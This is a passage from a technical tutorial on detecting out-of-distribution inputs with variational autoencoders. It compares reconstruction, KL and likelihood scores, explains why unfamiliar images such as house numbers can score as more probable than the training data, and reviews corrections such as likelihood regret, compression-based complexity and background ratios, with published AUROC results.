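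Anomalies with codes close to the origin occur in practice. In the house-number test, Matsubara and colleagues found that erasing part of an image tended to lower its KL term slightly. They suggest that the damage hid distinctive features, leaving the encoder with less to represent. An extreme case occurs in the linear example if a program replaces missing values with their training averages. An input with every value missing then has a squared error of 0 and the lowest possible KL term, so the guard needs a separate check for missing data.

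When an image has missing pixels, the encoder can distort both kinds of score. In *Tractable Representation Learning with Probabilistic Circuits*, Braun, Sidheekh and colleagues (2025) compared a VAE with a model that had the same decoder architecture but whose encoder can calculate a code from whatever pixels are available. As they removed up to 95% of the pixels at random, the VAE's reconstructions deteriorated quickly, while the other model's remained recognisable. The experiment measured reconstruction rather than OOD detection, but it suggests that a familiar scene with missing pixels may get a misleading code.

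### Studies that test both kinds of score

The cleanest comparison comes from robot navigation, where Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025), in *InFeR*, computed both reconstruction error and the KL term from the same trained VAE, so the score was the only difference. They tested it on 180 ten-second recordings, half of which ended in a failure. The failures were blacked-out cameras, blocked paths and obstacles that suddenly appeared close to the robot. The KL term detected them better than reconstruction error did.

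The images suggest why. Reconstruction error was high around fine textures that had nothing to do with the failure, and it often missed a blocked path when the obstacle had few visible features. A blank wall is easy to reconstruct even when it blocks the robot's way. Wang and colleagues suggest that the latent code is less noisy because it leaves out much of this detail. Their detector also uses a KL term, but they train its encoder to predict the robot's actions instead of reconstructing images. The better of their two versions clearly outperformed the VAE with either score.

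Results on radar data were different. Rouzoumka, Terreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-Space Metrics for Complex-Valued VAE Out-of-Distribution Detection under Radar Clutter*, trained VAEs on background echoes and tried to detect targets, with thresholds set for a 1% false alarm rate. On synthetic data, reconstruction error detected the weakest targets. On real sea echoes, it was also best on average, but it did much worse on targets not moving towards or away from the radar. For those targets, the Mahalanobis distance did better and a classical radar detector did best. The KL score did worst throughout.

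This comparison is less controlled, because the model for reconstruction error had 12 latent dimensions and the one for the latent scores had 32, and the weight on the KL term also differed. Rouzoumka and colleagues also used a nonstandard KL score, which compared each code with a Gaussian fitted to the background data, using the average of the encoder's variances as its covariance. That covariance leaves out how much the encoder means vary between inputs. In the linear example, the same method would divide the squared latent mean by 0.125 in the first direction and by 0.5 in the second. A shift of 2 would then score 3.5 in the first direction, where it is one standard deviation, and 2 in the second, where it is two standard deviations. This may partly explain the weak result, which therefore isn't strong evidence against the ordinary KL term.

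The kind of input probably matters too. A camera image contains a lot of detail that is irrelevant to navigation, and all of it adds to the reconstruction error. The synthetic radar inputs had only 16 values each, so they contained much less irrelevant detail that could obscure a target.

Park, Adosoglou and Pardalos (2020), in *Interpreting Rate-Distortion of Variational Autoencoder and Using Model Uncertainty for Anomaly Detection*, went further and removed the decoder. They trained the encoder alone to match its output to the prior on normal images, then used the KL term as the score. In each test, one class of images was normal and the other nine were anomalies. The table gives the average AUROC over the ten classes.

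| Images | VAE, reconstruction error | Encoder alone, KL term |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.901 | 0.947 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.869 | 0.915 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.582 | 0.644 |

This training objective rewards posterior collapse, so the method works only if the encoder learns to return the prior for normal images but not for others. Park and colleagues left out the bias terms to make it harder for the encoder to give every image the same code. This would still happen if the encoder's final weights were all zero, so the method relies on training not reaching that state.

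The KL term accounts for only part of the gain. The encoder scored each image 20 times with half of its units randomly switched off, and images whose results varied got a higher score. Without this step, the AUROC was noticeably lower on all three datasets. The VAE didn't use this step, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of replacing reconstruction error with a latent score.

The digit results also depend heavily on which data are normal. When Park and colleagues trained a VAE only on 1s, its reconstruction error reached an AUROC of 0.998. An and Cho's score of 0.136 came from the reverse test, in which 1 was the anomaly. A model can often reconstruct shapes simpler than those it was trained on, but it usually fails on more complex ones. Any test of a reconstruction score should therefore include anomalies simpler than the normal data.

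### Using both scores

A guard that computes reconstruction error already runs the encoder, so adding a latent score takes little extra computation. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) proposed combining the two scores in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, to catch inputs that the decoder reproduces well but whose codes lie far from those of normal inputs. They report that the combination often improved on reconstruction error alone.

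Adding the raw scores may not work. In one screw-hole image that Matsubara and colleagues analysed, the KL term was about 70 nats and the normalised error about 140,000, so the KL term had almost no influence on the total. One remedy is to standardise each score before adding, by subtracting its held-out average and dividing by its held-out standard deviation. Another is to give each score its own threshold and raise an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold, with stricter thresholds to keep the total number of false alarms the same. Neither remedy detects a fault that leaves both scores normal, such as the blend of 0 and 1, which had a low reconstruction error and a code between those of the two digits.

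## Scoring inputs by likelihood, and why unfamiliar inputs can score higher

A VAE is a density model, so a guard can score an input by its negative log-likelihood and flag inputs with low likelihood. The model determines how the score weights reconstruction error and the latent code, so nobody has to choose the weights by hand. On images, however, the score often ranks unfamiliar inputs as more normal than the training data.

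### From the ELBO to a tighter bound

The ELBO estimates the log-likelihood with the least computation. In the linear example it is exact, because the encoder matches the true posterior, but in a neural VAE it is usually too low.

The importance-weighted bound reduces that error. The guard draws S codes and averages their weights before taking the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_S(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{p(x|z_s)\,p(z_s)}{q(z_s|x)}\right], \qquad z_s \sim q(z|x)$$

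Dividing by q(z|x) corrects for how often the encoder samples each code, so the expected weight is exactly p(x). With S = 1, the bound is the ELBO. It tightens as S grows, converging to log p(x).

Suppose the weight for some input is either 1 or 9, with equal probability. Then p(x) is the mean, 5, and ln p(x) is 1.61. The ELBO is the average of ln 1 and ln 9, which is 1.10. Averaging the weights of two independently sampled codes gives 1, 5 or 9, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the bound rises to 1.35.

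Each extra code requires another decoder pass. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, used 16 codes for their VAEs, and Havtorn and colleagues used up to 250. If the encoder's distribution is far from the true posterior, nearly all the weights are tiny and even 250 codes may leave a large gap.

A tighter bound doesn't necessarily make a better guard. The ELBO probably underestimates the likelihood of unfamiliar inputs more than that of normal ones, which helps detection, and a tighter bound removes that error.

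### House numbers that look more probable than the training data

Nalisnick and colleagues reported the reversed ranking in 2018. They mostly analyzed Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow converts an image into a code of the same size through reversible steps, so the model can compute the likelihood exactly. They trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They trained another on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST and tested it on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The table gives bits per dimension, where lower means more probable.

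| Training set | Training images | Test images, same source | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.39 | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.90 | 2.96 | 1.83 (digits) |

The gap of 1.07 bits per dimension comes to about 2,300 nats over the 3,072 values of a colour image. The whole distribution of house-number likelihoods had shifted upwards, so a few odd images did not cause the gap. Glow models trained on celebrity faces (CelebA) and on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection, also gave house numbers higher likelihoods than their own training data. The CIFAR-10 model gave the highest likelihoods of all to images of a single flat colour, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

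A VAE and PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, showed the same shift on both pairs in the table. Averaging five Glow models barely changed the result. Swapping the datasets removed the problem, and a Glow model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers. Havtorn and colleagues saw the same asymmetry with hierarchical VAEs.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, measured how badly likelihoods from several kinds of model rank images. The simplest model was a single full-covariance Gaussian fitted to the pixels. The table shows AUROCs.

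| Training set → unfamiliar set | VAE, 64 latent dimensions | VAE, 512 latent dimensions | Autoregressive model | Single Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → faces | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Faces → CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Faces → house numbers | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| TinyImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
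| TinyImageNet → house numbers | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The ranking is reversed for four of the six pairs. The Gaussian has no encoder, no lower bound and no hidden layers, yet it fails on the same four pairs as the deep models. A VAE builder therefore can't expect a better encoder or a tighter bound to solve the problem.

Likelihood is even less reliable when someone can choose the input. Choi and colleagues altered images to raise their likelihood under a VAE trained on handwritten digits. Likelihood then ranked every altered image as more normal than real digits (an AUROC of 0), while the KL term detected them all.

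### Data that vary less than the training data

A very simple model reproduces the reversal. Suppose a model treats each input value as an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the training data follow this distribution. Apart from a constant, the log-density of a value x is −0.5x², so for data with mean 0 its average is minus half the variance. That is −0.5 for the training data and −0.125 for unfamiliar data with variance 0.25. The unfamiliar data score 0.375 nats higher per value on average, or 1,152 nats over 3,072 values, even though the model fits the training data perfectly.

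Nalisnick and colleagues generalised this argument. If the training distribution p* and the unfamiliar distribution q have the same mean x₀, then to second order

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big\}$$

The matrix ∇² log p(x₀) is the curvature of the log-density, which is negative around a peak, and the two Σ are the covariance matrices. When the curvature is negative, data with less variance has a higher average likelihood. They applied the formula to a restricted Glow that stretches every image by the same factor. House numbers have about the same mean as CIFAR-10 photographs and less variance in all three colour channels, so the formula predicts that house numbers will get the higher likelihood whatever the network's weights. It also correctly predicts the order of the ImageNet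 results. To test the effect of variance directly, they reduced it by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, and the likelihood of both datasets rose.

But pixel variance explains only the direction of the gap. By their figures, house numbers have about 83% of the variance of CIFAR-10 photographs. A model with independent Gaussian pixels would therefore give house numbers an advantage of about 0.13 bits per dimension, whereas Glow gave them 1.07. The rest probably comes from correlations between neighbouring pixels. In a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, the log-density curves most sharply in the directions where the training data vary least, which for photographs means fine detail. House-number images are mostly smooth, so they gain the most in these directions.

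### Edges and textures count for more than content

Havtorn and colleagues argue that low-level features such as edges dominate the likelihood, and that these features are much the same in familiar and unfamiliar images. They trained one hierarchical VAE on clothing and another on digits, then gave both the same images. The two models' features correlated strongly in the lowest layers and less in the higher layers.

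The clothing VAE also reconstructed digits well. Replacing the codes in the lower layers with samples predicted from the layers above made the reconstructed digits resemble clothing. In a similar test on faces, a pair of sunglasses first turned into ordinary glasses and then disappeared. The upper layers hold the content, but the KL term sums over all latent dimensions, most of which are in the lower layers. Measured by the ELBO, the clothing VAE used 0.317 bits per dimension for digits and 0.420 for clothing, so digits scored as more likely, and its AUROC was 0.268.

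Research on other models has found similar results. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found that flows learn local pixel correlations and transformations that are not specific to the training images. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports that likelihood falls as an image's estimated complexity rises.

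Two experiments separate content from low-level detail. Wang and colleagues changed the content and kept the detail similar by training VAEs on CIFAR-10 and using unrelated classes from CIFAR-100, which comes from the same original collection, as the unfamiliar images. The VAEs' likelihood reached AUROCs of only 0.51 and 0.59. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, kept the content and changed the detail by adding faint random noise to images of house numbers. Once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01, the AUROC of a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 was close to 1. The digits were still legible, so a change in content can't explain the change in ranking.

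Havtorn and colleagues consider it expected, and even desirable, that a density model can score unfamiliar inputs higher than familiar ones. A good compression program should also use fewer bits for a plain image than for a busy one, even if it wasn't designed for that kind of plain image. A guard, however, needs a score that is lower for unfamiliar inputs.

### When lower entropy outweighs the mismatch

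Entropy, the average negative log-density of data under their own true distribution, makes the idea of "plain" and "busy" data exact. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split the average likelihood into an entropy term and a divergence term. For training data P, unfamiliar data Q and a model p, the difference in average log-likelihood is

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\|p) - \mathrm{KL}(P\|p) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

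A guard needs this difference to be positive. If the model fits the training data well, KL(P‖p) is small, and the unfamiliar data scores higher on average whenever its entropy is lower than the training data's by more than KL(Q‖p), the mismatch between the unfamiliar data and the model.

In the unit-variance model, data of variance 0.25 have a mismatch of 0.318 nats per value, but their entropy is 0.693 nats lower than that of the training data. They therefore score 0.375 nats per value higher than the training data, as before. If the datasets swap roles, the mismatch is 0.807 nats and the new data's entropy is 0.693 nats higher, so the training data score 1.5 nats per value higher. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same asymmetry between CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers.

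The equation is an identity that holds for every model, so it can't explain why a model trained on animals and vehicles has such a small mismatch with house numbers.

### Typical sets

Samples from a high-dimensional standard Gaussian lie in a thin shell away from the centre, although the density is highest at the centre. In 3,072 dimensions, the shell's radius is about √3072 ≈ 55.4, and the log-density there is 1,536 nats (half the squared radius) lower than at the centre. Yet the chance that a sample falls within even half that radius is below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, because the vastly greater volume further out more than makes up for the lower density.

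Information theory calls the region where samples do fall the typical set. For a sequence of N independent inputs, it contains those whose average log-density is within a small margin ε of its expected value:

$$\Big|\,H(p) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n)\Big| \le \varepsilon$$

By this standard, an input can be suspicious because its likelihood is too high. In a follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick and several of the same colleagues conjecture that this explains the reversal. If so, house numbers lie in a high-density region that CIFAR-10 photographs almost never occupy.

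The evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues flagged likelihoods far from the training median in either direction. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, this raised AUROC from 0.09 to 0.81 for one of their VAEs and from 0.04 to 0.85 for the other. For CIFAR-10 against faces, AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.47 and from 0.76 to 0.61. The follow-up paper reports that results for the same pair of datasets vary drastically with the model.

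Choi and colleagues measured how far the codes that Glow produces lie from the centre. The codes should resemble a standard Gaussian, which would put them at a distance of about 55.4, but the average distances for photographs, faces and house numbers were all between 42 and 54. Even the training data did not lie at the expected distance, so deviation from it is a poor test for unfamiliar inputs.

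Two counterexamples show that lying on the shell doesn't make an input typical, even for an ideal Gaussian. Wang and colleagues describe an input that repeats the same two numbers. If the squares of the two numbers add up to 2, the input lies exactly on the shell, although no random sample would look like it. Li and colleagues, in their critique of OOD detection, point out that measuring distance is an arbitrary choice. The average of the input values also concentrates, around 0, and by that measure the centre is typical. An input in which every value is 1 has a typical distance, but its average is 55 standard deviations too high.

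### Errors where there are no training data

If the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs contains no house numbers, their density under it is practically zero, and a model that gives them a high density is wrong. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the higher scores of unfamiliar inputs to such errors and question the typical-set account. They also prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without an assumption about which unfamiliar data matter.

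The necessary error can be tiny. Suppose a model is right about everything except that it assigns 1% of its probability to house numbers. The log-likelihood of each training photograph falls by 0.01 nats out of about 7,400, which no held-out test would reveal. House numbers score on average only 4.6 nats (the logarithm of 100) below what a perfect model of house numbers would give them. If their entropy is lower than that of the photographs by more than about 4.6 nats, they score higher on average than the photographs. The two explanations are therefore compatible, because the error puts some probability on house numbers and their low entropy concentrates it into a high density.

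Error can also come from a model that is too simple. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives an example where a single Gaussian fitted to one-dimensional data peaks at 0, a value highly atypical of the data. Engineers usually select models by their likelihood on held-out data from the same source, which doesn't test regions where that data rarely falls.

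Wang and colleagues ran one of the few experiments in which the true density was approximately known. They drew their data, 80,000 images, from a trained VAE. They also made unfamiliar images by setting half of the latent code to zero, which moved the codes towards the centre of the prior. The source VAE gave these images higher likelihoods than ordinary samples, so a correct model should rank them higher too. An autoregressive model and an energy-based model (a network that learns an unnormalised density) both ranked them higher. But the energy-based model's likelihoods for the two groups overlapped far more than the source VAE's, which means that its densities away from the training data were inaccurate.

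So a reversal can be genuine, but a learned density can also be wrong where there are no data to correct it. For real photographs, nobody knows the true density, so the learned one can't be compared with it. One sign of error is that Choi and colleagues' separately trained Glow models disagreed more about house numbers and faces than about CIFAR-10 photographs. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) also leans towards Zhang and colleagues' view, though with reservations.

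### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a model without any error would not be enough. A density is probability per unit of volume, so it changes when a change of coordinates stretches or squeezes the space. For a reversible transformation f,

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

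Suppose that the pixels of an image are independent and that every brightness between 0 and 1 is equally likely. An image with brightness 0.1 everywhere then has the same density as one with 0.9 everywhere. If we store the square of each brightness instead, the density of a pixel with original brightness x becomes 1/(2x), which is 5 for the dark pixels and 0.56 for the bright ones. Over 3,072 pixels, the dark image's log-likelihood is higher by about 6,750 nats, although squaring has not changed the information in either image. Cameras routinely apply a similar nonlinear curve to brightness.

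Le Lan and Dinh show that, under mild conditions, a reversible transformation can turn any continuous distribution into a uniform one, in which every point has density 1. No density threshold can then tell inputs apart, and every input passes the typicality test. Another transformation can give each point any chosen density level, and so can completely reverse the original ranking. They conclude that anyone who uses density to find anomalies is making an assumption about the coordinates and should state it.

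The argument is sound for continuous data, but it doesn't explain the results on house numbers. Digital images have a finite number of brightness levels, and a model can give each level a probability instead of a density. Relabelling the levels leaves those probabilities unchanged. The VAE and the PixelCNN that Nalisnick and colleagues tested both used probabilities, and both still reversed the ranking. The choice of coordinates matters more for a VAE with a Gaussian decoder, and for measurements that an engineer might put on a logarithmic scale.

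### When a worse model detects better

Li and colleagues (2025) object to likelihood scores for a more basic reason. A guard needs the probability that an input is OOD, and by Bayes' rule this depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{p(\mathrm{OOD}\,|\,x)}{p(\mathrm{ID}\,|\,x)} \propto \frac{p(x\,|\,\mathrm{OOD})}{p(x\,|\,\mathrm{ID})}$$

ID stands for in-distribution. The ratio doesn't depend on the coordinates, because changing them multiplies both densities by the same factor. A VAE supplies only the denominator.

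In their one-dimensional example, normal data have mean 0, OOD data have mean 2, and both have variance 1. The correct model, with mean 0, gives an AUROC of 0.855 when inputs are scored by likelihood. Moving the model's mean to −2 lowers its average log-likelihood on normal data by 2 nats but raises the AUROC to 0.921, because values near 2 are now much further from the model's centre than normal ones are. This shift helps only if we already know where the anomalies will be. If the OOD data have mean −2 instead, the correct model still reaches 0.855, but the shifted one falls to 0.145.

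Their experiments on real data support this. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the internal features of an ImageNet classifier, then gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix. At every step, the fit to normal data got worse and detection of new classes improved. Among flows of different sizes trained on faces, the poorest models were also poor at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs, but beyond a certain point AUROC fell as likelihood improved. A large diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, was very poor at detecting photographs of textures but did reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals. None of these models was a VAE, but a VAE's training objective also rewards a good fit to the training data.

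Li and colleagues also describe training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, and a model that has learned the breeds perfectly will assign any dog a hundredth of the likelihood it assigns any cat. That difference is useless to a guard meant to catch pictures of aeroplanes. A density is informative only at the level of detail at which the user defines "unfamiliar", and training on raw pixels doesn't set that level.

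Researchers still distrust the plain likelihood for images. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists it as an unreliable indicator and looks for signals elsewhere in the model.

### Tables, sensors and other data

Nearly all this evidence comes from images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested the likelihood on 47 tabular datasets, where each input is a row of separate measurements. They trained a simple flow on half of the normal rows, tested it on the other half and all the anomalies, and compared it with 13 other detectors.

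The flow had the best average AUROC, 0.858, against 0.836 for the runner-up. It fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, of yeast proteins, where it scored 0.465. Eight of the 13 rivals also fell below 0.5 there, so that dataset is probably hard. Kim and colleagues propose a formal definition of the reversal that compares the flow with its rivals, and by this definition none of the 47 datasets shows one. The count of AUROCs below 0.5 is more convincing, because the definition requires large gaps and is therefore hard to satisfy. Kim and colleagues chose every detector's settings by its average AUROC on these same datasets, which requires labelled anomalies, an advantage that would be missing in practice.

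They offer two reasons for the difference. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, and the columns are less strongly correlated than pixels are. To compare correlation, they estimated how many directions the data really vary in. The estimate was about 11 out of 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 7 out of 10 for one table of telescope measurements.

Reducing the dimension of the images by compressing them into fewer independent components weakened the effect but did not remove it. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and house numbers as the unfamiliar set, the AUROC rose from 0.08 with 1,024 components to 0.35 with 30. The ranking was still reversed, since 0.35 is below 0.5.

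The unit-variance model's results suggest that how much the data vary also matters. The table shows the model's AUROC for unfamiliar data that vary less than the training data and for unfamiliar data that vary more.

| Number of values | Unfamiliar variance 0.25 | Unfamiliar variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Adding more values to each input strengthens the existing ranking, whether it is right or wrong. If the anomalies in the 47 tables had mostly varied less than the normal rows, the flow would have failed even with ten columns. It presumably did well because most anomalies have values far from the normal ones, as fraudulent payments and readings from failing machines often do.

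For a table with a few dozen varied columns, then, likelihood is a reasonable first choice, although Kim and colleagues tested flows, and a VAE gives only a lower bound on the likelihood. Audio, vibration signals and long sensor recordings have thousands of strongly correlated values, so they will probably behave more like images. For either kind of data, the engineer should list the faults that would make an input quieter or simpler than normal, such as a muted microphone or a sensor stuck at its average reading, and test those first. Passing images through a pretrained network and scoring the resulting features can also help. Kim and colleagues found no reversal on ten sets of such features from images and text, although for some sets the likelihood was barely better than chance.

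In the linear example, a stuck sensor that returns 0 in all three directions gets the highest possible likelihood, 1.25 nats above the average for normal inputs. An upper limit on the likelihood wouldn't catch it, because with only three values, many normal readings fall close to the same point. A guard based on the typical set can instead score several readings together. If normal readings are independent, the average log-likelihood of 100 of them has a standard deviation of 0.11 nats, so the average for a sensor stuck throughout all 100 is about twelve standard deviations too high.

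The engineer also needs to choose the coordinates before training. Converting a column from euros to cents adds the same constant to every log-density, so it doesn't change the ranking. Taking the logarithm of a column does change the ranking, because it multiplies each density by the original value, which makes large amounts look more normal than before. The engineer should use the scale on which equal steps matter equally for the application, and keep it fixed.

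## Corrected likelihood scores for variational autoencoders

The likelihood of an image depends on how simple it is as well as on how familiar it is. Most corrections compare the likelihood with a second quantity that depends on simplicity in much the same way, so that this influence largely cancels. They can be written as

$$S(x) = \log r(x) - \log m(x)$$

where m is the model's estimate for the input and r is a reference. The score is high when the reference accounts for the input much better than the model does. In the ratio that Bayes' rule requires, r is a stand-in for the density of OOD inputs, which a VAE can't supply.

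| Score | Reference r | Model m |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood regret | The VAE with its encoder refitted to this input | The VAE |
| Input complexity | A file compressor | The VAE |
| Background ratio | A VAE trained on noisy images | The VAE |
| Layer ratio | A hierarchical VAE | The same VAE with its lowest layers drawn from the prior |
| Intensity correction | A perfect reconstruction | The VAE |

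### Likelihood regret

A trained encoder has to serve the whole training set. Likelihood regret, which Xiao and colleagues designed specifically for VAEs, measures how much a single input would gain from an encoder of its own:

$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \max_{\mu,\,s}\,\mathrm{ELBO}(x;\mu,s) - \mathrm{ELBO}(x;\mu(x),s(x))$$

The guard computes it as follows.

1. Estimate the input's log-likelihood with the trained VAE.
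2. Freeze the decoder and train the encoder on this one input. Xiao and colleagues used 100 steps of the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0001.
3. Estimate the log-likelihood again and subtract the first estimate.
4. Restore the encoder's original weights before the next input.

Because the decoder doesn't change, log p(x) is the same before and after refitting and cancels out. Regret therefore equals the amount by which refitting reduces the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior. It measures how poorly the encoder approximates the posterior for an input, not how improbable the input is.

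In the linear example, regret is zero for every input because the encoder matches the true posterior. Suppose the encoder's mean in the first direction can't exceed 2. For an input at 4, the true posterior mean is 1.87, which the encoder can produce, so refitting gains nothing. For an input at 8, it is 3.74, and refitting gains about 12 nats. Regret can detect unfamiliar inputs only if the encoder approximates their posteriors poorly.

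Xiao and colleagues estimated the likelihood with the importance-weighted bound both before and after refitting. With enough sampled codes, both estimates would converge to log p(x), so the regret would vanish. A more accurate estimate can therefore make the score worse, and the number of codes should be the same in calibration and in operation.

The decoder must stay frozen, because the whole VAE can adapt to almost any single image. When Xiao and colleagues refitted both networks, the AUROC for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers fell from 0.875 to 0.195. They also tried optimising only μ and s, for 300 steps, which gave 0.843. This version is easier to run on many inputs at once, since each input has its own μ and s and no network weights change.

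Computing the regret took just under 0.3 seconds per image, about as long as one importance-weighted likelihood estimate. The result on house numbers varied little with the KL weight used in training (0.835 to 0.873 for beta between 0.1 and 10), but it fell to 0.790 for a VAE with four times as many channels. Xiao and colleagues found that large VAEs overfitted, which also raises the regret of normal test images.

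### Compressed length and background models

The 2019 paper that linked likelihood to image complexity also proposed a correction, which subtracts the length of the compressed image from the negative log-likelihood:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - C(x)$$

C(x) is the size in bits of the file that a lossless compressor such as PNG produces from x. A plain image has a high likelihood but also compresses to a short file, so it no longer looks normal merely because it is plain. The correction needs no second model and takes hardly any time.

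Ren and colleagues proposed the background ratio in the same year. They trained a second model on images in which random values had replaced some of the pixels. The noise is meant to destroy the content and leave the general background statistics, so that subtracting the two log-likelihoods isolates the content:

$$S(x) = \log p_{\mathrm{background}}(x) - \log p(x)$$

This requires training two models and computing two likelihoods per input. Xiao and colleagues also tried replacing 10%, 20% and 30% of the pixels and kept the best setting, so the results below, if anything, overstate the method's performance.

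The table gives their AUROCs for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. Regret is the version that refits the encoder.

| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Regret | PNG complexity | Background ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.912 | 0.265 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.008 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.792 |
| Clothing | 0.074 | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.807 |
| Faces | 0.465 | 0.714 | 0.641 | 0.447 |
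| Scenes (LSUN) | 0.494 | 0.691 | 0.624 | 0.632 |
| Random noise | 1 | 0.994 | 0.032 | 1 |
| Single-colour images | 0.258 | 0.974 | 1 | 0.470 |

Regret is the only score in the table without a reversed ranking, although PNG complexity does better on house numbers. Regret is still weak on faces and on LSUN, a collection of photographs of rooms and buildings. A threshold low enough to catch 80% of the LSUN images would also flag 46% of normal images.

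The choice of compressor strongly affects detection. With JPEG2000 in place of PNG, the AUROC on scenes fell from 0.624 to 0.315. For a VAE trained on clothing and tested on digits, it fell from 0.946 to 0.553. Xiao and colleagues also tested a standardised sum of reconstruction error and Mahalanobis distance, the combination Denouden and colleagues had proposed. Its AUROC on house numbers was only 0.279.

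### Why corrections that work elsewhere fail on VAEs

Both corrections looked much better on the models they were designed for. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, Havtorn and colleagues list published AUROCs of 0.950 for input complexity with Glow and 0.930 for the background ratio with PixelCNN.

Xiao and colleagues argue that a correction can easily outweigh the likelihood differences it is meant to adjust in a VAE, because those differences are small. A flow or an autoregressive model describes every pixel, so its likelihoods for different kinds of image lie far apart. A VAE has to pass the image through a narrow code, which loses detail, so its likelihoods lie closer together.

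For example, suppose that PNG needs 5 bits per value for a photograph and 8 for random noise. The Glow model that Xiao and colleagues trained needed 4.05 and 9.38 bits, so its corrected scores would be −0.95 and 1.38, and the noise would clearly be the more anomalous. If a VAE needed 6 and 8.5 bits, its corrected scores would be 1 and 0.5, and the noise would look more normal than the photograph. The VAE's uncorrected likelihood ranks the two correctly, but the correction reverses the order because the VAE's gap of 2.5 bits is smaller than PNG's gap of 3.

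The background ratio fails for a related reason. It depends on how differently the two models predict individual pixels, and the narrow code smooths out much of the fine background in both models' predictions.

Not all of the trouble is specific to VAEs, though. When Xiao and colleagues trained Glow on house numbers and tested it on CIFAR-10, input complexity reached only 0.518. A VAE trained on house numbers did about as badly. PNG complexity scored 0.524, while the plain likelihood scored 0.982. If the normal data are simpler than the anomalies, the simplicity effect helps the guard, and a correction removes that help.

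Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Resultant*, argue that a new score should beat the plain likelihood on the well-known hard dataset pairs and at least match it on the easy ones. They found that most published scores don't do so consistently. The demand seems fair, since the builder of a guard rarely knows whether the next anomaly will be simpler or more complex than the training data.

### Comparing the layers of a hierarchical VAE

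Because the upper layers of a hierarchical VAE hold more of the content, Havtorn and colleagues can compare the model with a version of itself. They encode the input, keep the codes in the upper layers, and draw the lowest k layers from the prior given those upper codes. This gives a second lower bound on the log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}^{>k}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(x|z)\,p(z_{>k})}{q(z_{>k}|x)}\right], \qquad z_{>k}\sim q(z_{>k}|x),\quad z_{\le k}\sim p(z_{\le k}|z_{>k})$$

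The score is the difference between the two bounds:

$$\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}(x) = \mathrm{ELBO}(x) - \mathcal{L}^{>k}(x)$$

As with likelihood regret, log p(x) cancels when one bound is subtracted from the other. The prior can fill in plausible details of a familiar image from the upper codes, so the second bound is only a little lower. If a model trained on clothing is given a digit, the prior fills in clothing details instead, and the bound falls much further.

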